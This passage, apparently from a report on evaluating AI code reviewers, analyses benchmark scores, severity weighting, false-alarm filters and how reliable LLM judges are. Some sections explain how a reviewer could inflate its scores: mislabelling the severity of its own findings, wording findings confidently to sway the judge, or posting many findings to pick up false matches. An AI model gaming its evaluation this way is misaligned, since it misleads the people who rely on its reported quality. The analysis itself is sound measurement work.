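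The team started with about 1,000 past pull requests and narrowed them to 105. Some contain real findings and enough context to repeat the review. Others are clean or nearly clean, to test whether a reviewer stays quiet. A third group contains changes that DoorDash later reverted or had to fix in a hurry, to test whether a reviewer would have caught the problem before the merge.

To label the findings, the team asked the engineers who wrote the pull requests to annotate candidates. It then compared their annotations with the original findings and with the verdicts of an LLM judge that can investigate the evidence. The engineers had missed valid issues, accepted weak claims and sometimes misread the context of an old change. Where the sources disagreed, the team reviewed the evidence by hand and used the resolved cases to calibrate the judge.

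The answer key consists of 832 clusters of real findings, one for each distinct issue: 40 critical, 136 high, 271 medium and 385 low. The weights are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, respectively. The table shows six of the ten setups that DoorDash tested.

| Scout and reviewer | Cost per pull request | Real findings | Weighted recall | Weighted precision | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5 | $3.81 | 537 | 65.2% | 89.2% | 75.3% |
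| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 (in production) | $3.91 | 504 | 53.6% | 87.0% | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.35 | 396 | 45.8% | 82.3% | 58.9% |
| GPT 5.5 and GPT 5.5 | $5.95 | 276 | 19.9% | 91.5% | 32.6% |
| GPT 5.5 alone | $0.75 | 164 | 30.7% | 84.1% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | $0.65 | 115 | 20.2% | 89.8% | 33.0% |

DoorDash's production reviewer found three times as many real issues as GPT 5.5 used alone, at about the same precision. It cost five times as much and took 12 minutes per pull request instead of three. The setup with Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5 did even better and cost slightly less. A setup with Composer 2.5 as the scout and GPT 5.5 as the reviewer had the highest precision, 92.2%, but its weighted recall was only 18.0%.

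Adding a scout to GPT 5.5 produced more real findings but lowered its weighted recall from 30.7% to 19.9%. The added findings must have been mostly minor issues or duplicates. A plain count of real findings would have ranked the setup with the scout well ahead.

The answer key is the combined output of reviewers, so it omits any bug they all missed. A setup that makes many small remarks adds many low-severity issues to the key, which lowers the recall of setups that comment less. DoorDash doesn't report separate results for the clean and the reverted changes, although they test different abilities.

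### How the weights change the scores

DoorDash published recall for each tier, so anyone can recompute the headline figures:

| Severity | Issues | Weight each | Total weight | Recall, Kimi K2.6 and Fable 5 | Recall, production reviewer | Recall, GPT 5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 40 | 4 | 160 | 80.0% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| High | 136 | 2 | 272 | 77.9% | 50.0% | 55.9% |
| Medium | 271 | 1 | 271 | 56.8% | 53.5% | 20.3% |
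| Low | 385 | 0.5 | 192.5 | 46.8% | 51.4% | 4.2% |
| All, unweighted | 832 | | | 57% | 52% | 19% |
| All, weighted | | | 895.5 | 65.2% | 53.6% | 30.7% |

For Kimi K2.6 and Fable 5, the calculation is

(160 × 0.800 + 272 × 0.779 + 271 × 0.568 + 192.5 × 0.468) / 895.5 = 583.9 / 895.5 = 65.2%

The same setup found about 472 of the 832 issues, an unweighted score of 57%. Weighting raises the score because the setup found a larger share of the most serious issues than of the rest.

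The effect is much larger for GPT 5.5 alone. It found about 162 issues, or 19%, but their weight comes to

(160 × 0.375 + 272 × 0.559 + 271 × 0.203 + 192.5 × 0.042) / 895.5 = 275.1 / 895.5 = 30.7%

GPT 5.5 reported almost none of the low-severity issues, which make up 46% of the key but only 21% of its weight. Missing them therefore lowers the weighted score much less than the unweighted one.

The production reviewer's measured lead also depends on the weights. It leads GPT 5.5 alone by 33 percentage points without weights and 23 with them. If only critical and high issues count, and count equally, the lead is about one point (93 of 176 issues against 91). The production reviewer found 274 more issues in total, but nearly all of the difference is in the medium and low tiers. It found ten more critical issues than GPT 5.5 and eight fewer high ones. So a team that wants to catch only serious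 bugs benefits much less from the extra $3.16 per pull request than the headline scores suggest.

Some rankings survive a large change in the weights. The production reviewer beats Kimi K2.6 with Opus 4.8 overall, although the Kimi setup found four more critical issues. The two would tie only if a critical issue had a weight of about 21 instead of 4. Checks like this are easy to run when a benchmark publishes its results by tier. They matter because no one can derive the right weights from the data. Whether one critical bug should count as much as eight low-severity ones depends on what the software does.

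In other cases, the ranking depends on the weights. Kumar and colleagues applied the same four weights to their 150 samples. Claude Haiku 4.5 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 on plain F1, 0.365 to 0.343, but Sonnet led on weighted F1, 0.543 to 0.485. Kumar and colleagues present Haiku as the better reviewer, but a reader who cares mainly about serious bugs could conclude the opposite. Neither conclusion is very secure, because a script produced the answer key for the real pull requests in this set.

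Weighted scores are also less certain than plain ones, because they depend more on a few serious issues. With 40 critical issues, a recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since several issues can come from the same pull request.

### Who assigns the label

The simplest way to get severity labels is to have the AI reviewer label its own findings, as every setup in DashBench has to do. The results suggest that these labels can differ from the ones in the answer key. GPT 5.5 alone found 15 of the 40 critical issues, but DoorDash lists its precision on critical findings as "n/a". This is probably because recall uses the severity in the key, precision uses the reviewer's own label, and GPT 5.5 never labelled anything critical. If so, it understated the severity of all 15 issues, and a developer who read only the findings it labelled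 critical would have missed them.

If an AI reviewer's own severity labels determine how much its findings weigh, it can improve its score without finding anything new. Suppose it posts four correct findings that it labels low and four false ones that it labels medium. The correct findings weigh 2 in total and the false ones 4, so weighted precision is 2/6, or 33%. If it labels the correct findings critical instead, they weigh 16 and precision rises to 80%. It could also label doubtful findings low, so that any false ones lower its score less. A company could cause either effect unintentionally by adjusting the reviewer's prompt until the score goes up.

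Some of this may be happening harmlessly in DashBench. Of the 669 findings from Kimi K2.6 and Fable 5, 537 were real, so plain precision is 80%. Weighted precision is 89% because the errors were concentrated among low-severity findings, of which only 65% were real. The setup may simply have been less reliable on minor issues. Still, the weighting doesn't reduce the work of reading the 132 false findings.

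A separate judge is not scored with the severity labels it assigns. *CR-Bench-v2*, for instance, had each known bug labelled from its description and fix by a model that was neither a contestant nor a judge of the reviews. Every reviewer's recall is therefore calculated with the same weights. Precision is harder to weight because the answer key doesn't include false findings or valid extra ones. The judge must label these too, and should do so without seeing the tool's own labels.

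People who work on the software know best which failures matter. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends that a team's technical lead define Important and Nit in a file that the AI reviewer reads. A team can then block merges automatically based on the number of findings at each level, so a wrong label can hold up a good change or let a bad one through. Written rules make labels more consistent within a team but harder to compare across teams.

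Few evaluations score the severity label itself. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes tests that cover whether each finding from OpenAI's Codex identifies its priority, its location and the rule behind it. But the published result measures only whether Codex found the violations. It recovered 98% of required findings with custom rules and 58.3% without them.

### How often severity ratings agree

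The best data on severity comes from security, where Anthropic has used its Claude models to find vulnerabilities in open-source software and paid outside experts to check them. Carlini and colleagues report that the experts' severity ratings, which run from low to critical, matched Claude's exactly in 89% of 198 vulnerability reports and were within one level in 98%.

Schneier on Security objects that the 198 reports don't show how often the model flagged code that had no vulnerability. Anthropic (2026) has since published data on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard showing that, by November 2, outside firms had checked 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% as real. This suggests that most candidates that reach the experts are real, but it doesn't settle the objection, because Anthropic had prioritized the most serious candidates and over 31,000 others had no outside review.

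The dashboard also compares severity ratings for 1,868 vulnerabilities:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Exact agreement is 88.0%, and 97.9% of ratings are within one level, almost the same as in the smaller sample. But the firms rated about two thirds of these vulnerabilities high, so a model that rated everything high would agree exactly in 65% of cases and be within one level in 97%. The "within one level" figure is therefore almost no evidence about Claude's judgment. Exact agreement is better evidence, and it corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, which is good.

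The firms agreed least often with Claude's critical ratings, which carry the most weight. Claude rated 302 vulnerabilities critical, and the firms confirmed only 170 of those ratings (56%). With DashBench's weights, those 302 would total 1,208 by Claude's ratings and 915 by the firms'. Claude underrated few of the vulnerabilities that the firms considered critical, giving 170 of the 189 the top rating. In three quarters of all disagreements, Claude's rating was higher.

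Ordinary review comments would probably produce less agreement than this. Security experts share detailed conventions for rating vulnerabilities, while reviewers have no such standard for a confusing function or a missing test. If the experts saw Claude's rating before choosing their own, that would also have raised the agreement.

### Severity without knowledge of deployment

Claude's ratings agreed much less with those of the software's maintainers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports on 27 published vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found by May 2026. The comparison used the maintainers' ratings and independent scores from CVSS, a standard formula that rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Claude's rating differed in 14 of the 27 cases and was too high in 13 of those. Only one of the eight vulnerabilities Claude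 had rated critical kept that rating.

Twenty-seven cases are too few for a precise error rate, and Echo, the company that compiled them, sells supply-chain security software. Individual cases still show what went wrong. Claude rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs long sequences of automated tasks, as critical because an attacker could control other users' tasks. The maintainers scored it 2.3, which is low. An attacker would first need a privileged internal credential and could then reach only tasks whose names they knew. Claude also rated a flaw in MinIO, a storage system, as critical, while an outside firm rated it high and MinIO settled on medium. The attack required the system's most powerful credential and only let the attacker read data.

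In both cases, the bug was real and Claude was roughly right about the consequence, but the trigger was much harder to reach than it had assumed. The code shows what happens when someone with a certain credential sends a certain request, but often not who holds that credential. Anthropic explains its dashboard figures in a similar way. It says the outside firms' ratings tend to be lower because the firms take into account severity rules that project maintainers often apply and Claude can't see.

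The refund example has the same problem. A duplicate refund is critical for a large shop that issues thousands of refunds a day without checking them, but fairly minor for a small one whose owner approves every payment by hand, even though the diff would be identical. A reviewer can handle this by stating the assumption behind its label, for example "critical if refunds are automatic". A grader who knows the shop can then correct the label without repeating the whole review.

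Labels can also change when the code and its use stay the same. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of findings and the model's severity rankings differed by up to 30% between runs. *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025), which had GPT-4o rate usability problems in websites from 0 to 4, found that severity ratings varied more than decisions about whether a problem existed. Weighted kappa between evaluations was around 0.6, and much lower for a few sites. GPT-4o is an old model, but the pattern makes sense because raters choosing among five levels have more ways to disagree than raters answering yes or no.

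Finally, labeling each issue separately can miss harm that arises from a combination of issues. Carlini and colleagues describe a bug that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When another computer reported which range of data it had received, OpenBSD checked the end of the range but not the start. That mistake was normally harmless. A separate mistake could make the system write to an invalid address, but only if one number was both below one limit and above another, which seemed impossible. Because OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, an attacker could send a number so extreme that the comparisons overflowed and both conditions came out true. Together, the two mistakes let an attacker crash the machine remotely.

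Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos chain low-severity bugs into serious attacks. A grader who labeled the two OpenBSD mistakes separately might reasonably rate both low, for a combined weight of 1. A single entry for the remote crash they cause together would weigh at least 2 if the grader rated it high. The score then depends on whether the person who wrote the answer key noticed that the two mistakes were connected.

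## Holding down false alarms

An AI reviewer can usually find many more possible problems than an author wants to read about. If it posts them all, the author wastes time on false alarms and may start to ignore its comments, but if it posts only the most likely ones, it misses real bugs. Companies have tried several ways to remove false alarms, and most of these methods also remove some correct findings.

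### When a finding is worth posting

Trębacz and colleagues put precision ahead of recall when they built OpenAI's reviewer, because people stop using a noisy tool. Under their December 2025 rule, the expected benefit of a finding should exceed the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm.

Let p be the probability that the finding is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the cost of a false alarm. The author pays V either way, since nobody knows whether a finding is right until someone has checked it. F covers any further harm from a wrong finding, such as a needless change to the code or a loss of trust. The reviewer should post the finding if

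pS > V + (1 − p)F

Moving the terms with p to the left gives p(S + F) > V + F, so the condition is

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Here are the thresholds if checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10:

| Finding | Time saved if correct | Post if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Serious bug | 60 minutes | 15/70 = 21% |
| Moderate bug | 20 minutes | 15/30 = 50% |
| Small remark | 8 minutes | 15/18 = 83% |
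| Trivial remark | 4 minutes | 15/14 = 107% |

The trivial remark would need a more than 107% chance of being correct to be worth posting, so it never is. The same is true of any finding that saves less time than it takes to check, even a correct one. For example, the refund function does log "retrying" after its last attempt, but if fixing that saves 2 minutes, a comment about it wastes 3 minutes overall.

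A reviewer therefore has to judge severity and confidence together. A filter that posted everything above 50% confidence would drop a serious bug at 30%, although posting it would save 6 minutes on average (0.3 × 60 − 5 − 0.7 × 10). It would also post a small remark at 60%, which would waste about 4 minutes. A filter based only on severity would post a serious bug at 10% confidence and waste 8 minutes. In the refund example, a reviewer might be only 40% sure that the payment company fails to recognize repeated requests, but it should still post the duplicate-refund finding because the bug could cause double payments.

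A reviewer that followed this rule would tend to be wrong more often about serious bugs than about minor ones. The best setup in DashBench had the opposite pattern, with most of its errors among low-severity findings.

The rule depends on good estimates. Findings that a reviewer is 80% sure of have to be right about 80% of the time, and someone has to guess how much harm a bug would have done if it had reached users. F can also change, because a team may turn the tool off after the twentieth false alarm. V is easier to reduce. If the reviewer attaches a failing test that cuts the checking time to 1 minute, the threshold for the small remark falls from 83% to 61%.

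### CriticGPT

OpenAI had faced the same trade-off a year and a half earlier and did not know what balance to choose. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They then rated several critiques of the same code, noting whether each critique caught the inserted bug and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these ratings and used its predictions as the reward in training CriticGPT.

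CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors paid to review the code, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. It also invented bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than the contractors did. Longer critiques were more likely both to catch a given bug and to include a false one.

To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

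predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticized

where λ is a setting that favours longer critiques. Take a critique with two comments and a predicted rating of 3.0, and another with four comments and a rating of 2.4. With λ at 0.1, the short one wins by 3.2 to 2.8. With λ at 0.5, the long one wins by 4.4 to 4.0. Raising λ made the critiques more complete but added spurious claims. McAleese and colleagues could choose any point on that curve but didn't know which was best.

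When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments. The edited critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. However, editing takes a person's time on every review, and the experiment used short pieces of code that fitted in one answer.

### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

The reviewer that OpenAI later built into Codex can search the whole repository and run code. Trębacz and colleagues had people grade comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. With the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, whereas most other ways of reducing false alarms lower recall. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

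Instructions can shift the reviewer's balance between precision and recall. Trębacz and colleagues tried guidelines that ranged from "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues" to "share as many ...". The stricter guidelines raised precision and lowered recall. OpenAI chose a default that gives up a modest amount of recall, and teams can change that default in their own instruction files.

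With a small computation budget, the reviewer could find a large share of the serious issues that people had already confirmed, and extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. But the test contained only known issues, so a reviewer that used the extra computation to find new ones would get no credit for them.

OpenAI uses different checkers when it trains models to write code, because no person reads each finding during training. V is therefore close to zero, and a false alarm does little harm. If V is 0 and F is 1 minute, a bug that would waste an hour is worth flagging at any confidence above 2%. The training checkers can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer has to infer what the author wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both jobs. A model that learns to avoid flags from an over-sensitive checker may start to write overly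 cautious or stilted code.

### Stricter instructions

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to change the prompt. Anthropic lets teams put review rules in a file called `REVIEW.md`, and its documentation suggests several that reduce noise. A team can cap minor comments at five per review, skip generated files, or have the reviewer post only near-certain and severe problems in folders that matter less. It can also require the reviewer to cite a file and line for any claim about what the code does.

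Each rule can also block a correct finding. The evidence rule would remove the false claim that a new `max_retries` setting has no upper limit, because there is no such setting to cite. It might also remove the correct duplicate-refund finding, because that finding depends on how another company's system behaves.

gu-log's *After Opus 4.7* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's advice on prompts, warns against asking for all issues and for only high-severity issues in the same instruction. Opus 4.7 followed wording more literally than its predecessor, so it could treat the severity filter as the task and search less widely. The summary recommends asking for a complete review first and sorting the results by severity afterwards. A benchmark builder can then compare the full and filtered lists to see which real bugs the filter removed.

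### Refuting findings and voting on them

A second model can also try to disprove each finding. Anthropic's commercial reviewer has a verification step that checks each candidate finding against the code's behavior. The programmer behind the blog alexop.dev built a small reviewer in which a stronger model tries to refute each finding separately. Checking findings one at a time should help, because a model that reads a long and mostly accurate list may be less critical of the one bad entry.

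The team that develops Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a vote to its automated review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes agents that look for bugs in parallel and verifiers that vote on each finding. Findings that pass the vote are ranked by severity, and open findings block the merge. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by over 40%. Many other checks were in place, so the improvement can't be credited to the vote alone.

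What a vote costs in recall depends on how many verifiers have to agree. Assume that each verifier is right 80% of the time, about real and false findings alike, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | False findings posted | Real findings lost |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier decides | 20% | 20% |
| Two of three must approve | 10% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 1% | 49% |

A majority vote improves both figures. Requiring all three verifiers to agree removes almost every false alarm but also half of the real bugs. If the verifiers always made the same mistakes, all three rules would give the same result as a single verifier.

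That last case is the main objection in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's response to Anthropic's post. All of Anthropic's verifiers are Claude models, so they may share blind spots. In paddo's tests, Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one task in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. The models were writing code in these tests rather than voting on findings, so the evidence is indirect, but it shows that one model can make the same mistake across repeated runs.

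paddo also had models from other companies review changes that Claude had already reviewed, and then had Claude check their findings. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the second model found at least one serious bug that Claude confirmed. One was a refund that the code counted twice after the payment company Stripe timed out. Claude rejected about a quarter of the second models' findings as wrong, though that figure would include any correct findings that Claude misjudged. paddo calls the numbers rough. A single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review.

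Repeated reviews can add false alarms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. With this limit, the reviewer will miss bugs that would only have come up in later rounds, but a change that still draws new objections after three rounds may well need a different design.

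### Atlassian's comment ranker

Atlassian filters its AI reviewer's comments with a small trained model, the comment ranker, which predicts whether a comment will lead the author to change the code. It replaced filters that used an LLM to sort comments into categories and posted only those in some categories, which raised precision but lowered recall.

Atlassian collected over 53,000 comments that its reviewer had made on the company's own code and recorded whether the author later changed the commented line. It then trained ModernBERT, an open model for classifying text, to predict that outcome as a score from 0 to 1. The reviewer posts a comment only if its score passes a threshold, which Atlassian chose by testing different values on live traffic.

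The first version of the filter was trained on about 10,000 comments from a limited set of repositories. When Atlassian extended the reviewer to all its repositories, the share of comments followed by a change fell from about 40% to 33%. Retraining on the larger set brought it back to 40%. A filter like this needs fresh data whenever the code it covers changes. The filter didn't need retraining when Atlassian switched the model that writes the comments from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 3.5.

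The ranker reads only the text of the comment, so it can't check whether the comment is true. For example, the comment "If all three attempts time out, the loop ends and the code still records the refund" is correct about the refund change, but it would be false if the code raised an error after the loop. The ranker would give it the same score in both cases. It can learn which kinds of comments code authors tend to act on. If they often ignore warnings about rare failures, the ranker will learn to hide those warnings, including the correct ones. Atlassian reports that the reviewer still comments about as often as before, but not how many comments about real bugs the ranker removes.

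### Filtering in stages at Kuaishou

One study, *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), does measure the downside of each filter. Lu, Jiang and colleagues built an automated reviewer for the Chinese video company Kuaishou and tested it on C++ changes that had later caused real losses. They traced each fault report back to the merge request (another name for a pull request) that introduced the fault. The published percentages imply 45 cases.

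Their reviewer filters its comments in four stages:

1. A model writes comments and scores each from 1 to 7 on three questions: whether it is more than a nitpick, whether the problem is real, and how critical it is. The system drops any comment that scores 4 or less on either of the first two questions.
2. It sorts the rest by how critical they are and keeps the top few.
3. It merges the comments of three such reviewers and drops any that only one of them made.
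4. A validator goes back to the code, scores the remaining comments again and drops the weak ones.

Lu and colleagues use two main measures. *Key bug inclusion* is the share of the known faults that the reviewer found, which is a form of recall. The *false alarm rate* is the share of comments unrelated to the known fault, averaged over the merge requests. Valid extra findings therefore count as false alarms. Here are Lu and colleagues' results with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024:

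| Filter | Key bug inclusion | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no filter | 37% | 94% |
| Drop likely nitpicks and invented problems | 33% | 92% |
| Keep the top ten | 33% | 91% |
| Keep the top five | 26% | 90% |
| Keep the top three | 18% | 90% |
| Merge three reviewers' top five | 31% | 88% |
| Add the validator | 20% | 75% |

Keeping only the top three comments instead of the top ten lost nearly half of the faults but hardly changed the false alarm rate. This is probably because this stage ranks comments only by how critical the reported problem would be, so a false alarm that sounds serious can push out a real bug that sounds less serious. The posting threshold avoids this mistake by including confidence.

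The validator appears to help much more, but some of that comes from how the measure works. A merge request without comments counts as having no false alarms. The published figures imply the following numbers of merge requests:

| Result | Without validator | With validator |
|---|---|---|
| Found the fault | 14 | 9 |
| Posted only unrelated comments | 30 | 30 |
| Posted nothing | 1 | 6 |

With the validator, the system found five fewer faults, and just as many of its reviews contained nothing relevant. In the reviews that did find the fault, the share of unrelated comments fell from 68% to 44%.

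The loss of recall also depends on which model does the checking. With Mistral Large, the validator lowered the false alarm rate from 91% to 87% without losing any faults. With the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, it cut the number of faults found from nine to one. These are old models, and a current one would probably reject fewer correct comments. But a benchmark that reports only the final output can't show whether a reviewer missed a bug or found it and then filtered it out.

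### Counting noise with CR-Bench

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) separates valid extra findings from noise, which the Kuaishou measure doesn't do. Its benchmark, the first version of CR-Bench-v2, is built from the bug fixes in SWE-bench. For each fix, Pereira and colleagues used the project's history to find the pull request that had added the faulty lines, and discarded the case if more than one pull request had added them. An LLM then removed bugs that a careful review couldn't have prevented and rewrote each bug report as a short description. The full set has 584 pull requests. The team checked 174 of them by hand and used those for its tests.

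An LLM also labelled each bug with its cause, its effect and one of four severity tiers, from low to critical. In the checked subset, 93% of the bugs are medium or high severity.

A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorts each review comment into one of three groups. A bug hit identifies the known bug, a valid suggestion makes some other sound point, and noise is wrong, irrelevant or of no practical use. With H, G and N as the number of comments in each group,

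usefulness rate = (H + G) / (H + G + N)

signal-to-noise ratio = (H + G) / N

The ratio of useful to not-useful comments contains the same information as the usefulness rate, since it equals the rate divided by one minus the rate. But the ratio exaggerates differences between high rates. When the usefulness rate rises from 90% to 95%, the ratio rises from 9 to 19.

Pereira and colleagues compared two ways of reviewing. In the first, a model reads the diff once and lists the problems. In the second, based on a method called Reflexion, the model does the same, then rereads the diff and its own review to look for bugs it missed.

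| Model and method | Bugs found | Precision | Usefulness rate | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 47 (27%) | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2, self-critique | 57 (33%) | 5.1% | 66.1% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 32 (18%) | 3.5% | 74.3% | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, self-critique | 48 (28%) | 3.2% | 47.7% | 0.91 |

Self-critique found more bugs with both models but made the reviews much noisier. Based on the published rates, it added about 160 noisy comments for ten more bugs with GPT-5.2. If each noisy comment takes 15 minutes, as in the earlier example, that is about four hours per additional bug, compared with nearly nine for GPT-5-mini. Four hours is worth spending to catch a bug that would corrupt customer records, but not to catch a misaligned button.

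With self-critique, GPT-5.2's precision rose even though its reviews got noisier, because precision here counts only bug hits as correct and the self-critiquing agent made far fewer valid suggestions. Self-critique would therefore score higher on F1, while a single pass has the better signal-to-noise ratio.

The experiment doesn't show that self-critique always adds noise. The prompt told the agent that it had probably missed important bugs and instructed it, "When in doubt, KEEP the issue." An agent with the opposite instruction might have removed noise and lost bugs. The noise figures also depend heavily on the judge. Three judges graded the same comments for CR-Bench-v2 and rated 37%, 75% and 96% of them useful, which would correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of 0.6, 3 and 24.

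### Clean pull requests

Every pull request in CR-Bench and the Kuaishou test contains a known bug, so a reviewer is never wrong to suspect a problem. In everyday use, many changes have nothing seriously wrong with them, and the reviewer should post nothing. Testing whether a reviewer does this requires clean pull requests.

Their effect on precision is easy to calculate. Let b be the share of pull requests with a bug, h the number of correct findings per buggy pull request, n₁ the number of all findings per buggy pull request, and n₀ the number per clean one. If every finding on a clean pull request is false, then

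precision = bh / (bn₁ + (1 − b)n₀)

In a benchmark without clean pull requests, b is 1 and the term with n₀ disappears. Suppose two reviewers each post one finding on every buggy pull request and are right half the time. Reviewer A posts nothing on clean pull requests, while Reviewer B posts one finding on each. Both have a precision of 50% on a benchmark made only of buggy pull requests. In a project where one pull request in ten has a bug, A's precision is still 50%, but B's is 5%.

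The best tool in SWR-Bench, like Reviewer B, reported about as many findings on clean pull requests as on the others. Its precision was 17% with half of the pull requests clean. If nine in ten were clean, it would be about 3%.

Imbue (2026) ran a small test of this kind, in which an AI reviewer examined 15 programming tasks that a coding agent had already solved. It raised issues on 8 of them. Six were requests for more tests, and two concerned logic errors or possible failures. When another agent acted on the comments, most of the code still worked, but one solution broke because the agent made changes beyond those requested. Imbue found that this was more likely when comments included the reviewer's full reasoning. If agents apply findings automatically, the harm from a false alarm includes any bugs they introduce in response, so the reviewer needs a higher threshold for raising an issue.

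Fifteen tasks are too few for a reliable rate. Imbue's two more serious findings also suggest that some of the "correct" code may have been wrong. A clean pull request is one with no *known* issue, so a benchmark builder should have someone check the findings on clean changes before counting them as false. Clean changes also need to be about as large as the buggy ones, as they are in SWR-Bench, because reviewers post less on short changes. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines received findings, compared with 31% of those with under 50.

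Figures from everyday use can't replace this test. OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes by itself, which could mean that it doesn't comment on sound code or that it misses many bugs. Anthropic reports that engineers mark under 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, but that figure leaves out false alarms that engineers ignore without marking.

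## How reliable the LLM judge is

Most of the scores in the preceding sections depend on an LLM judge. Judges make mistakes when they match findings with the answer key and when they decide whether an unmatched finding is true. These mistakes don't simply cancel out, and they can raise or lower a tool's score or change its rank.

### Agreement and chance

The usual way to test a judge is to have people label a sample of the same cases and count how often the judge gives the same label. This raw agreement can be high even if the judge is bad at telling the cases apart. Suppose a person and a judge each label 100 findings, each labels 90 of them "match", and they agree on 90. If the judge had picked 90 findings to label "match" at random, both would choose "match" about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "no match" about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would still agree on about 82 of the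 100 findings.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The low value reflects a real weakness. The person labelled ten findings "no match", and the judge agreed about only five of them.

When a judge compares every finding with every entry in the key, the imbalance usually goes the other way, because most pairs are unrelated. For example, eight findings and five entries make 40 pairs. If three pairs match, a judge that labeled every pair a non-match would agree with a careful person on 37 of the 40 (92.5%), but its kappa would be zero.

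Kappa is hard to interpret when one answer is very rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared Gemini 3 Flash with human annotators. The model's kappa was 0.85 on file reading but about zero on two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred. The paper attributes the low values to rarity. If nearly every case is harmless, chance agreement is close to 100%, and a few disagreements can push kappa to zero. A judge that missed every violation would also have a kappa of zero, and there are too few examples to tell whether Gemini can detect these violations.

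Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge is too generous or too strict. Both kinds of judge can have the same kappa, but a generous one raises a tool's measured precision and a strict one lowers it. To correct a score, we need to know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

### How judge errors change precision

Let a be the share of true findings that the judge accepts and r the share of false findings that it rejects. If a tool's true precision is p, its reported precision is

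reported precision = a × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)

because the judge also accepts some false findings. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (reported precision + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true findings and 20% of false ones, and the measured precision is 40%. The true precision is then (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 29%. Out of 100 findings, about 29 are true, and the judge accepts 26 of them. It also accepts 14 of the 71 false ones, for a total of 40.

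With the same judge, other scores would change as follows:

| Reported precision | True precision |
|---|---|
| 30% | 14% |
| 40% | 29% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 86% |

This judge overstates any precision below 67% and understates any above it. It also shrinks differences between tools, so a true difference of 10 percentage points is measured as 7. If a judge accepts true and false findings equally often, a + r equals 1 and the formula divides by zero. Precision can't be recovered from such a judge's verdicts because they contain no information about it.

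The ranking of tools stays correct if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them, but those rates may differ. Suppose two tools both have a true precision of 40%, but one words its findings so confidently that the judge accepts 35% of its false findings instead of 20%. That tool's reported precision is 57%, and the other's is 48%.

### How false matches raise recall

Recall is especially sensitive to false matches because every finding is another chance for a missed issue to count as found. Suppose a tool missed an issue but posted ten findings about other things, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each pairing. The chance that it accepts at least one is

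1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

With only two findings, the chance would be 10%. A tool can therefore raise its measured recall by posting more findings, even worthless ones. Matching findings to key entries one to one limits this, but helps less when a tool posts many more findings than the key has entries.

The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. They probably come in clusters, since a vaguely worded entry could lead to several false matches. If the judge always made the same decision about all ten pairings, the chance of a false match would be only 5%, so the real chance is probably between 5% and 40%.

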